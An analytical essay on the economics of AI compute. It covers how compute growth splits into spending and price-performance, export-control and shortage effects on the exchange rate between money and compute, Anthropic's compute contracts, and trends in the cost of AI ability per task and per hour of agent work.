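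Combining trends from different samples can give badly wrong results. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Dividing the 5-fold annual growth in compute by that figure would imply that operations per dollar rose 2.1-fold a year, and would cut spending's share of compute growth to 54%. In none of Epoch's multi-year price series did operations per dollar rise nearly that fast. The trends don't match because the cost trend starts four years earlier than the compute trend and covers different models.

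Epoch AI estimated the cost of 124 final training runs from 2009–2022 and found that cost grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.1 times (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). It calculated most of those costs by dividing each model's compute by the general price-performance trend, so growth in cost had to be close to growth in compute (0.7 orders of magnitude a year) minus growth in price-performance (0.12). The difference is 0.58, and the fitted costs gave 0.51. Using these costs to split compute growth into spending and price-performance therefore only returns the price trend used to calculate them.

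The choice of models mattered even more. Among 25 unusually large systems since late 2015, costs grew only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6 times. Two early, very expensive game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, made later growth look slow. At the faster rate, the cost of the most expensive training run would pass $233 billion in 2032, a sum equal to about 1% of US GDP in 2021. The study's preferred forecast started from a higher cost but used the slower rate, and reached the same sum in 2040. Epoch's current rate of 3.5 times a year is faster than both, so the slowdown assumed in the preferred forecast has not yet appeared in training costs.

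The cleanest splits take compute and spending from the same dataset. In Epoch AI's data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5 times a year while their hardware cost doubled every year. Each dollar therefore bought 1.25 times as much performance as the year before, and spending accounts for 76% of the growth. That share is close to the 78% for training runs, which came from figures with mismatched dates.

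Epoch's data on chip sales allow the same calculation for each year. The table shows yearly totals of Epoch's quarterly figures for all the chips in the series, including those that run finished models.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, in 2025 dollars | $39 billion | $120 billion | $196 billion |
| Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.08 |
| Growth in spending | | 3.1× | 1.6× |
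| Growth in performance per dollar | | 1.2× | 1.9× |
| Growth in performance bought | | 3.8× | 3.1× |
| Spending's share of that growth | | 84% | 43% |

In 2025, the performance bought tripled, and falling prices per unit of performance contributed more to that growth than extra spending did. Spending growth fell from 3.1-fold to 1.6-fold, which on its own would have suggested that the expansion of AI was slowing sharply. A long-run split such as 78% to 22% is therefore a poor guide to any one year, especially one when a new generation of chips arrives.

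Compute growth can also be split into physical parts, which do not match the financial ones. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports an Epoch breakdown for frontier models since 2018, in which the number of chips grew about 1.7 times a year, the length of training runs 1.5 times and the speed of each chip 1.4 times. Faster chips usually cost more, so a 1.4-fold gain in speed raises compute per dollar by less than 1.4 times. Longer runs raise the amortised cost of training but not the purchase cost, since the developer uses the same chips for more months. Purchase spending would therefore explain less of the growth in compute than amortised spending does.

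### Algorithms and compute from 2012 to 2020

In a 2023 argument about what had driven AI progress between 2012 and 2020, the two sides compared different kinds of growth. One side held that better algorithms had mattered more than cheaper compute. The compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, on the measure that gave Hernandez and Brown their 25-fold figure for 2012 to 2018, and the price of compute had fallen by less. The other side replied that the comparison should use the total compute in a training run instead of its price. That total had risen more than 10,000-fold, as developers went from spending a few dollars on a run to spending tens of thousands.

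These figures are compatible. If price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, as in Epoch's study of 2006–2021, a dollar bought about 10 times as much compute at the end of the eight years as at the start. A 10,000-fold rise in compute would then have required about 1,000 times as much spending, which fits the rise from a few dollars to tens of thousands.

Comparing 44 with 10 is relevant when the budget is fixed, as it nearly was for a university group whose grant hardly grew. A researcher with the same budget in 2020 as in 2012 would have gained more from better algorithms than from cheaper chips.

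In the runs that developers actually carried out, algorithms contributed a 44-fold gain and physical compute grew 10,000-fold. Together they raised effective compute 440,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 71% of that rise (54% from higher spending and 17% from cheaper compute) and algorithms for 29%. Algorithms were therefore not the main reason why the systems of 2020 were so much stronger, although the first side was right that they did more than falling prices.

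Neither comparison shows what would have happened if chips had not become cheaper. Without the 10-fold fall in price, effective compute would have risen 44,000-fold only if budgets and algorithms had developed exactly as they did. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and they would have run fewer if compute had been more expensive. Companies might also have spent less on a technology that gave them less for each dollar. Some of the gains credited to algorithms and spending may therefore have depended on cheaper chips.

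The 44-fold figure is open to dispute. It comes from a single task, and reducing operations does not always shorten training by as much, because some methods that save operations use the chips less efficiently. One objector went further and said that general algorithmic efficiency had hardly improved compared with hardware. But estimates of algorithmic progress in computer vision range from 0.1 to 1.0 orders of magnitude a year, while physical compute grew by about 0.6. Over eight years, the lowest estimate gives a 6-fold gain, less than the fall in the price of compute, and the highest gives a 100-million-fold gain, far more than the growth in compute per run. The choice of estimate can therefore decide both comparisons, so the split for 2012–2020 is only as reliable as the 44-fold figure.

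### When the physical unit changes

So far, "compute" has meant arithmetic, but Epoch's Inference Performance Index measures chips' capacity for running AI agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index, which estimates how many agents' requests a chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* explains that in the standard case, each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier material already in memory, and the chip processes about 1,000 new ones. The new tokens need fairly little arithmetic, but the chip has to keep the earlier material available throughout. A chip with more and faster memory can therefore serve many more requests, even if its peak arithmetic speed has improved much less.

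The world's agent capacity rose 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Blackwell chips explain most of the gap between this increase and the 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit operations. By mid-2026 they supplied about 73% of the agent capacity but only 50% of the peak arithmetic.

The effect of the GB300's shortfall on Kimi K3 depends on how other chips perform. If older chips also reach only half their predicted throughput, the growth rate is unaffected. If only Blackwell chips fall short, all delivering half of what the index predicts, growth would still be at least 2.9-fold. Agent capacity therefore probably grew faster than arithmetic capacity, though perhaps by much less than the headline figures suggest.

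The gap between the two measures can also go the other way. In Epoch's earlier study of machine learning hardware, computing performance doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and memory speed doubled about every four. At those rates, work that depends on memory would have grown more slowly than arithmetic. An analyst therefore can't use one conversion factor between operations and agent capacity for every period.

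The price of compute depends on the physical unit used to measure it. On Epoch's index, one GB300 does the agent work of eight H200s. If it costs twice as much as an H200 (a ratio chosen for illustration), a dollar spent on GB300s buys four times as much agent capacity. By Epoch's figures, the GB300 has only 2.33 times the peak performance per dollar of the H100, and Epoch uses the H100's specifications and price for the H200 as well. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and its main improvement is more memory, which the price-performance series doesn't count. A company that trains models and one that serves agents could therefore buy the same chips at the same price but face different exchange rates between money and compute.

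Computing power can also grow at a different rate from the number of chips or from power capacity. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026 when counted in chips, but doubled in computing power as newer models replaced older ones, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold each year. A forecast of computing power based on gigawatts would have to include that yearly gain of about a third in computing power per watt.

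Epoch expects growth in agent capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the whole stock grew 4.6-fold. If yearly additions keep growing 3.3-fold, growth in the stock will fall towards that rate. Epoch's model also predicts a smaller gain from the next generation of chips. Moving from the H200 to the GB300 raised agent capacity per chip eightfold, but moving from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200 is predicted to raise it about 2.2 times.

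## Where money and compute cannot be exchanged at the usual rate

Converting money to compute at an average price assumes that the buyer pays roughly what others pay, can legally buy the best chips, can find them for sale and has work that suits those chips. Many AI buyers fail at least one of these conditions, and for some the average rate is wrong by a factor of three or more.

The table shows how much the rates differed in late 2025. It applies Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar ratios to a $1 billion budget spent only on chips, with an H100 priced at $26,000.

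| Chip | Who pays the price used | Performance that $1 billion buys, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| H20 (third quarter of 2025) | Nvidia's customers in China | 12,300 |
| H100 | Nvidia's customers | 38,500 |
| GB300 | Nvidia's customers | 89,600 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 168,000 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 226,000 |

### Chips at cost and chips at a sale price

The TPU v6e gives 5.88 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, but Epoch prices the TPU at Google's procurement cost and the H100 at what customers pay Nvidia. The ratio therefore compares how much performance a dollar buys Google with how much it buys an Nvidia customer, and is a poor guide to which company designs the better chip.

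Nvidia's profit could account for most of the gap. Suppose 75% of an H100's price is Nvidia's margin, roughly the gross margin Nvidia has reported for the whole company in recent years. At production cost, a dollar would buy four times as much H100 performance, and the TPU's lead would shrink from a factor of 5.88 to about 1.5. The TPU leads the newer GB300 by a factor of 2.5, and this lead would disappear if Nvidia's margin on the GB300 were about 60%. So the GB300 may well cost less to produce than the TPU for the same performance, even though it is far behind in the table.

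The ratio also does not apply to outside customers. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has agreed to lease TPU equipment from Broadcom, one of Google's manufacturing partners, for about $161.2 billion. Anthropic has also promised Google at least $114.5 billion for TPU capacity up to 2033. These sums include other companies' profits and, in Google's case, the cost of running the chips. Dividing them by Google's procurement cost would therefore overstate how much compute Anthropic will get.

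Even for Google, the cost of using a TPU includes more than procurement, because Google also gives up any rent a customer would have paid for the chip. Procurement cost is the right price for estimating how much compute Google can afford, but an estimate of what Google sacrifices to train a model should use the market rent.

Companies that design their own chips also look smaller in dollars than in compute. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 made up 5% of the spending in Epoch's data and 11% of the performance.

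### Equal budgets under export controls

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on chip exports to China. It cut the chip's peak speed by much more than its price, so a dollar spent on H20s bought 0.32 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s. A laboratory that could buy only H20s would have had about a third of the compute of a laboratory that spent the same budget on H100s.

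From the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $18.5 billion on H20s, in 2025 dollars. At the H100's price per unit of performance, that money would have bought the equivalent of 710,000 H100s, but it bought the equivalent of only about 224,000. An analyst who used that same price to estimate spending from the stock of H20s would get $5.8 billion, less than a third of what buyers paid.

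The gap also grew quickly. In the first quarter of 2024, a dollar spent on the other chips in Epoch's table bought 3.2 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H20s. By the second quarter of 2025 it bought 6.4 times as much, because buyers elsewhere had moved to Blackwell chips while the H20 had stayed the same. A fixed correction for Chinese spending, such as dividing by three, would have been out of date within about a year.

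Epoch warns that its prices are especially uncertain for chips sold into restricted markets. But the H20 would have had to sell for about a third of Epoch's price to match the H100's compute per dollar, so a moderate error in the price wouldn't account for the difference. The comparison depends more on the type of work, because the H20 has at least as much memory as the H100. Its disadvantage is therefore smaller in agentic inference, which depends heavily on memory.

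Export law also changes over time. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were made for the Chinese market before the H20 and do arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the usual rate between dollars and peak operations would have been roughly right for that purchase. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad or buys Chinese-designed chips faces a different rate from one that buys H20s.

### When more money raises the price

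Shortages affect buyers everywhere. An AI processor needs stacks of fast memory right beside it, and a specialised step called advanced packaging joins the two. Three companies make nearly all of this memory, and TSMC of Taiwan does most of the packaging. New production lines take a year or more to build. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory and the factories can make eight million stacks a year, the industry can produce at most a million chips a year, however many processors it has and however much buyers offer.

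Extra spending then mostly raises prices. How much of it turns into compute depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. If that elasticity is a constant *e*, then

growth in compute = (growth in spending)^(e ÷ (1 + e))

with both growth figures as multiples. The table shows what happens when total spending doubles.

| Elasticity of supply | Compute bought | Price |
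|---|---|---|
| 0 (output cannot rise) | 1.00× | 2.00× |
| 0.5 | 1.26× | 1.59× |
| 2 | 1.59× | 1.26× |
| Very large | 2.00× | 1.00× |

An analyst who assumes the old price would expect twice as much compute in every row. The error is largest over a few months, when factories cannot expand, and shrinks over several years. It is also much larger for the whole industry than for a single company, which can often double its compute by outbidding others for existing chips.

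Anthropic's 2026 accounts show that it paid higher prices for compute in a tight market. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at $5.56 billion in the second quarter. Spending in the third quarter was 77% higher, at $9.86 billion, but part of that spending went on $5 billion of short-term capacity bought at higher prices.

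The increase in compute depends on the premium paid for it. If the whole $5 billion fell in the third quarter and all the earlier capacity was at long-term prices, compute would have grown by 59% at a premium of 25%, by 47% at a premium of 50%, and by 32% at a premium of 100%.

A large premium is plausible, because Anthropic could afford one. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, it spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.29 billion, or nearly $7 for each dollar spent. Even at twice the usual price, extra capacity would bring in several times its cost as long as customers were waiting for it. Gan infers that Anthropic values its research compute even more, since it could have sold some of that capacity to customers but kept it. With buyers like this, prices can rise a long way in a shortage before demand falls.

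Sellers may also ration compute instead of raising its price. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) says, citing reports on a leaked filing, that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes a warning from the draft prospectus that Anthropic's compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" by suppliers. If a supplier refuses to sell, dividing the buyer's budget by the posted price overstates how much compute the buyer can get.

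This evidence shows that computing capacity was short, but not how much of the shortage came from memory or packaging. Power and finished data centres can also run short.

The total value of a long contract is a poor guide to the price of compute. CNA reported from Anthropic's draft filing that the company had committed $31.4 billion to Microsoft and up to $84.5 billion to Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. The public filing four weeks later put those commitments at $44.9 billion and $120.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, an increase of 43% in each. Anthropic may have ordered more chips, agreed to pay more for them, or both. The filing doesn't give the capacity in gigawatts, so readers can't tell which.

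Rents can also fall during a boom. H100 rents fell between 2023 and 2024, so converting 2024 spending at the 2023 rent would have understated the compute it bought. A company on a long contract may keep paying the old price after market rents have risen or fallen.

### A pool of unlike chips

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to offer shares to the public, describes the company's compute in two ways that seem to conflict. In a passage Gan quotes, it calls the compute "a single, fungible pool" that Anthropic directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Fungible means that one unit can stand in for any other. The filing also warns that if Anthropic's needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly.

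Both can be true, because they cover different periods. Managers assign chips from the pool day to day. In *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, Albergotti (2025) reports that most of a group of one million Trainium2 chips did inference, but Anthropic used some for training in the evening and paused that work during the day, when customers were more active. The warning is about contracts that last five to ten years, over which the work itself may change. Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects the problem.

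Anthropic also uses different kinds of chips: Trainium, TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. It has said that this lets it match each workload to the chips that suit it best. Matching helps because each chip's performance for its price varies by job, so a job may run much less well on the wrong chips.

Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI built and now rents to Anthropic, shows how much a cluster's usefulness can depend on the job. Tom's Hardware describes the data centre's mix of chip types as a handicap for training SpaceXAI's Grok models but workable for Anthropic's inference. In a large training run, the chips regularly combine their results before any of them can continue, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. If half the chips are twice as fast as the rest and every chip gets the same amount of work, the cluster runs as if all its chips were slow and loses a third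 of its combined speed. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but this is harder to organise. In inference, separate groups of chips answer separate requests, so the fast groups don't have to wait.

IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes the deal as covering training and inference on roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips. The contract may well allow both, even if the site is better suited to one. The chip count is therefore a fair measure of what Anthropic rents, but it may overstate how large a model Anthropic could train there.

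Moving work between sites also costs money. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move off SpaceXAI's chips would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, for duplicate capacity, changes to its systems and slower service. This is a rough estimate from investor research, based on the deal's scale at the time. If compute were perfectly interchangeable, Anthropic would only need to find other chips at the same price and would avoid most of this cost.

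Adding up the speeds of different kinds of chips usually overstates how useful a company's compute is, because some of the chips may not be able to do the job in question at full speed. The error is small for a company with varied work, which can find a suitable job for most chips, but larger for one that wants to use all its chips for a single training run.

### Steps that must run in order

Adding chips, even identical ones, does not always shorten a training run. Training updates the model's parameters many times, and each update starts from the result of the one before. More chips can process more text per update, which reduces the number of updates needed, but beyond some point the extra text improves each update very little. A run that needs a million updates at one second each takes 11.6 days, even if the developer has unused chips.

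Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the limit. If a share *s* of the original time goes on steps that more chips cannot shorten, then with *n* times as many chips

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If such steps take a tenth of the time, ten times as many chips make the job 5.3 times as fast, and no number of chips can make it more than ten times as fast. The job also costs more, because ten times the chips running for 19% of the time use 1.9 times as many chip-hours. The number of useful operations hasn't changed, so each one costs nearly twice as much.

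An estimate that divides the operations in a job by the speed of a larger cluster gives too short a time and too low a cost when some steps must wait for earlier ones to finish. The same limit applies to an AI agent, because a language model normally writes each token after the ones before it. More chips let a company run more agents at once but do much less to speed up any one of them.

### Compute in place of money

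Converting compute into money also has limits. A developer can't pay its staff, buy data or settle an electricity bill in chip-hours unless the recipient agrees to take them. Otherwise, it first has to sell the compute or something made with it.

A company can also save money to spend later, but it can't recover the hours its chips stand idle. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, as CNN Chile reports, even though it was short of compute.

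The resale value of chips tends to fall as better ones arrive. At the end of 2025, an H100 would have had to sell for about $11,200, less than half its original price, to match the peak performance per dollar of a new GB300. The older chip's higher power use per operation would lower its price further, while a shortage could keep it from falling as far. Compute under contract can be even harder to turn back into money. About 80% of the $518 billion in Anthropic's draft prospectus was non-cancelable or due regardless of use, according to CNA.

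Lenders accept chips as security, though usually with other support. Epoch AI describes a company that borrows to buy TPU racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the debt from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks and limited support from Broadcom, so they don't rely on the resale value alone.

Stephanie Chan argues in *Compute As Money* that compute could become much easier to convert if AI became general enough to do any kind of work. Owners could then turn compute into almost anything else, as people do with money, by using it to do paid work, obtain resources (with the help of robots) and influence people. Compute might even convert more widely than money. If governments restricted access to chips, people with money might be unable to buy compute, but owners of compute could still use it to earn money. The H20 is a mild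 present-day case, because Chinese buyers could still exchange money for compute, but the law left them with a worse rate.

Chan does not conclude that compute would replace money. Money is a means of payment, a standard measure of value and a store of value. Chips suit these roles badly because they differ from one another, wear out, and are hard to divide or move. Cloud computing credits would do better, since a provider could divide them finely and might let owners transfer them. But other providers probably wouldn't accept them, and the performance a credit buys could still vary with the chip, its location or the time of day.

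Such credits have a precedent in Kenya, where many people without bank accounts used mobile phone minutes as currency in the 2000s. But Chan notes that most returns to commodity money have followed weak institutions or economic collapse. An economy run largely by AI might have other reasons to adopt compute as currency, but she leaves open whether it would.

She also leaves open whether compute would hold its value. It has usually lost value as technology improved, but it could gain value if demand grew faster than supply, or if better AI did more with each chip. She suggests that in an economy made up mostly of AI systems, the supply of compute and the demand for it would grow at the same rate, keeping its value stable. This argument is weak because an AI economy, like a human one, could build chips faster or slower than it found uses for them.

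Some evidence suggests that compute can become more valuable to its user even as chips get cheaper. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute spending rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. But Anthropic had a leading model and more customers than it could serve. An owner of the same chips with no such model or customers could only have rented them out at the market rate.

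## Measuring what a given level of ability costs

Operation counts and chip prices don't measure what a model can do. The cost of ability can be measured for a fixed level, such as answering 80% of a set of exam questions correctly, or for the best result available at the time. In recent years, a fixed test score has become several times cheaper each year, while the cost of the record score has risen.

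### Less compute for the same score

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers.

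Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the fall at about 6-fold a year. They combined many tests into one scale of ability and assumed that

ability = *k* × log₁₀(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the ability gained from ten times as much compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from families of models that differ mainly in size, and then worked out *b* for every other model. The yearly rise in *b*, divided by *k*, gives the yearly saving in orders of magnitude. But their *k* rests on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. If the true *k* were 30% smaller, the same rise in *b* would mean a 13-fold saving each year instead of a 6-fold one. If it were 30% larger, the saving would be 4-fold.

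A more direct method is to find, for each level of ability, the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through them. An informal analysis did this for models released between March 2023 and September 2025, using an index of ten benchmarks. The median of its lines gives a 16-fold yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level, and a weighted average gives nearly 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. The analyst's overall judgement was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried a similar calculation, got a median of about 10-fold with a range of 2 to 400, and called it unreliable.

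One critic blamed the high figures on Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3. Both used a lot of compute for their ability, so the next models to match them looked very efficient. When the analyst removed them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so they were not the main cause. The wide scatter in the estimates is harder to dismiss. Newer models are also more likely to have trained on material that resembles the tests, which would make progress look faster than it was.

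Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction in training compute a year. But the newer model cost more to use, because it wrote many more tokens before answering at a similar price per token. Part of the saving in training compute therefore became a cost for users, which a measure based only on training compute would miss.

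The 16- to 60-fold estimates describe how quickly other developers catch up with an ability that already exists. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a stronger one. The leading developer has no stronger model to imitate. The lower estimates are therefore better for forecasting what the largest training runs will achieve. The higher estimates are noisy but more relevant to how existing abilities spread.

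### From compute to the user's bill

The price a user pays for a task has four parts:

price = tokens × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

Better algorithms reduce the number of tokens and the operations per token, cheaper hardware reduces the cost of each operation, and competition reduces the markup. Suppose a new model uses twice as many tokens, but each token needs a quarter of the operations, compute costs 30% less, and competition halves the markup. The price of the task then falls 5.7-fold, while the compute it needs only halves.

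Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this price directly for April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a careful buyer wouldn't choose it. The table shows how many times cheaper a fixed score became each year, with 90% intervals.

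| | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | AIME (competition mathematics) | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) |
| Best-value open models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | too few |
| Same, after removing hardware gains | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) | too few |
| All models | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |

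The cost of a given level of ability is usually said to fall 5- to 10-fold a year. That is reasonable for science questions and mathematics, but the result for software depends on only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

Developers of the open models in the table have published the parameters, so any company can host them. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect competition to keep the price of these models near the cost of running them. On the mathematics test, the price fell 11.7-fold for all best-value models and 4.7-fold for open ones. Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of that gap to shrinking margins on closed models. The gap is small on the science test.

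Removing the gain from cheaper hardware leaves a fall in price of about 3-fold a year, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as algorithmic progress. They took Rahman's 30% gain in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in price, but it is a 23% fall. The mistake hardly matters, because the remainder is between 3.1-fold and 3.6-fold a year on both tests with either the correct figure or Epoch AI's newer 49% gain. The choice of models matters more. When they included open models that were poor value, the price on the science test fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone would explain.

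This 3-fold saving is in inference, so it doesn't confirm the 3-fold saving in training compute from 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a model's size, and so its compute per token, grows with the square root of its training compute. By that rule, a 3-fold saving in inference corresponds to a 9-fold saving in training, which is between the 6-fold and 16-fold estimates. The rule is rough, because developers often train a small model on extra data so that it takes less compute to run.

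Epoch AI's Emberson and Roodman (2026) found a faster fall in *The Plunging Price of Thought*. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they estimated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 47% each quarter, or about 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks since 2023. Like Gundlach and colleagues, they counted the tokens each model used. In their most striking example, the cost of one science question at a fixed score fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 in under 18 months. That is a fall of at least 80-fold a year, which is far from typical.

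These rates vary partly because the cost of an ability falls faster soon after a model first reaches it, so no single rate describes how fast AI gets cheaper. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a given score fell by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) just after a model first reached it, but by only 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

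Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to offer a new ability can charge extra until rivals arrive. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that the price can then fall much faster than the cost of production. Companies also cut prices to win customers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cut or froze their prices within six weeks. An analyst who mistook such cuts for algorithmic progress would overestimate how much more work the world's existing chips could do.

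### Price per token and price per task

Most published prices are per token, and official statistics often follow each product's price over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much that method misses. Suppose a company sells a model for $10 per million tokens and then launches one twice as capable at the same price. An index that follows each model's own price records no change, although buyers now get more for their money. A hedonic index instead estimates how price depends on ability and uses that to calculate how the price of a given ability has changed.

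Zhu found that the price per token at constant ability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), using 21,024 list prices and an ability scale built from 64 benchmarks. Tracking each model's own price showed a fall of only 7%. The average list price of the benchmarked models on sale rose slightly, so all of the fall at constant ability came from newer models being more capable.

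A fall of 40% a year makes ability 1.7 times cheaper each year, far less than the 5- to 10-fold found by Gundlach and colleagues. Zhu's index averages over the whole market, while theirs follows the best-value models. This difference can't fully explain the gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above two fixed levels of ability, and those prices fell by only 37% and 57% a year. The two studies also cover different periods, and many models had already passed Zhu's lower level when his series began, so the steepest price falls at that level may have already happened.

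The result depends heavily on the dates. The first version of the paper, in August 2026, used data through that month and implied a fall of 52% a year. Zhu later found that the index had dropped in August mainly because he had switched price sources. For models priced in both July and August, the median change was zero. Starting in February 2025 instead of January reduces the fall to 35% a year. February and September 2025 account for half the total decline, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026. Zhu warns against using the rate as a forecast.

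The price trend also depends on the ability scale, and a scale that ranks models correctly can still give the wrong trend. Zhu suspected that six of the ten benchmarks linking older models to newer ones had leaked into training data. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but altered the distances between them, and one version of the index then fell 32% a year instead of 59%.

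Users pay for completed tasks, and a more capable model may use more tokens on each one. The August version of the paper also reported a result for the price per task, which Zhu withdrew in November. The revised estimates start in different months because each method needs a different amount of earlier data:

| Start of series (all end in July 2026) | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
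|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

These figures are consistent with either a large rise or a large fall. Their main weakness is that the token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The figures also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options, so they don't contradict the 13-fold fall.

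### What the best result costs

The cost of achieving the best available score has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the record-holding model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. This can happen while prices fall because the last gains in a score can take far more computation. In their example, the price of inference falls 10-fold but a gain of one percentage point takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. The trend is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders in the period.

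Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much progress came from spending more on each question. Among best-value models on the science test, progress at constant cost was about half as fast as progress overall. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the overall rate, but only to 66% if the cost per question stayed the same. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the software and mathematics tests. They suggest that extra training had improved models on those tests without raising their running costs as much.

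### The hourly cost of an AI agent

A rising bill is less worrying if models are also doing longer jobs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would take) that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The philosopher Toby Ord asked how much that work costs. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), defines a model's hourly cost as

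hourly cost = cost of attempting a task at the model's 50% time horizon ÷ length of that horizon

If a model has a two-hour horizon and a two-hour task costs $30 to attempt, the hourly cost is $15. The hours are the time a human would take to do the task, however quickly the model works. If the horizon and the cost of a task both triple, the hourly cost is unchanged and the model is as competitive with human workers as before.

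For this calculation, Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows as spending on a task increases. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of one, and lines further to the left represent lower hourly costs. METR's total spending on a test wouldn't work here, because METR runs each model until more computation stops helping, and often well beyond that point, to find the best it can do.

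For each model, Ord found the leftmost of these lines that touches its curve. He calls the point where they touch the sweet spot, and the model's cost per hour is lowest there. Beyond it, a 1% increase in spending extends the horizon by less than 1%. The curve eventually flattens, and Ord marks the point where a 10% increase in spending adds only 1% to the horizon.

At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with about $120 an hour for the human engineers. The models' hourly cost was much higher on longer tasks. Grok 4's rose to $13 where its curve began to level off. GPT-5's rose from about $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, so one attempt went from about $10 to $240 for a task less than three times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times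 the human rate.

Those prices also buy only a 50% chance of success. If a person redoes every task that o3 fails, and checking the work is free, each hour of finished work costs $350 plus half of the person's $120, or $410. The same calculation for Grok 4, at $13, gives $73, which is still cheaper than employing a person for everything. These figures leave out the cost of checking and the lasting harm that some failures do.

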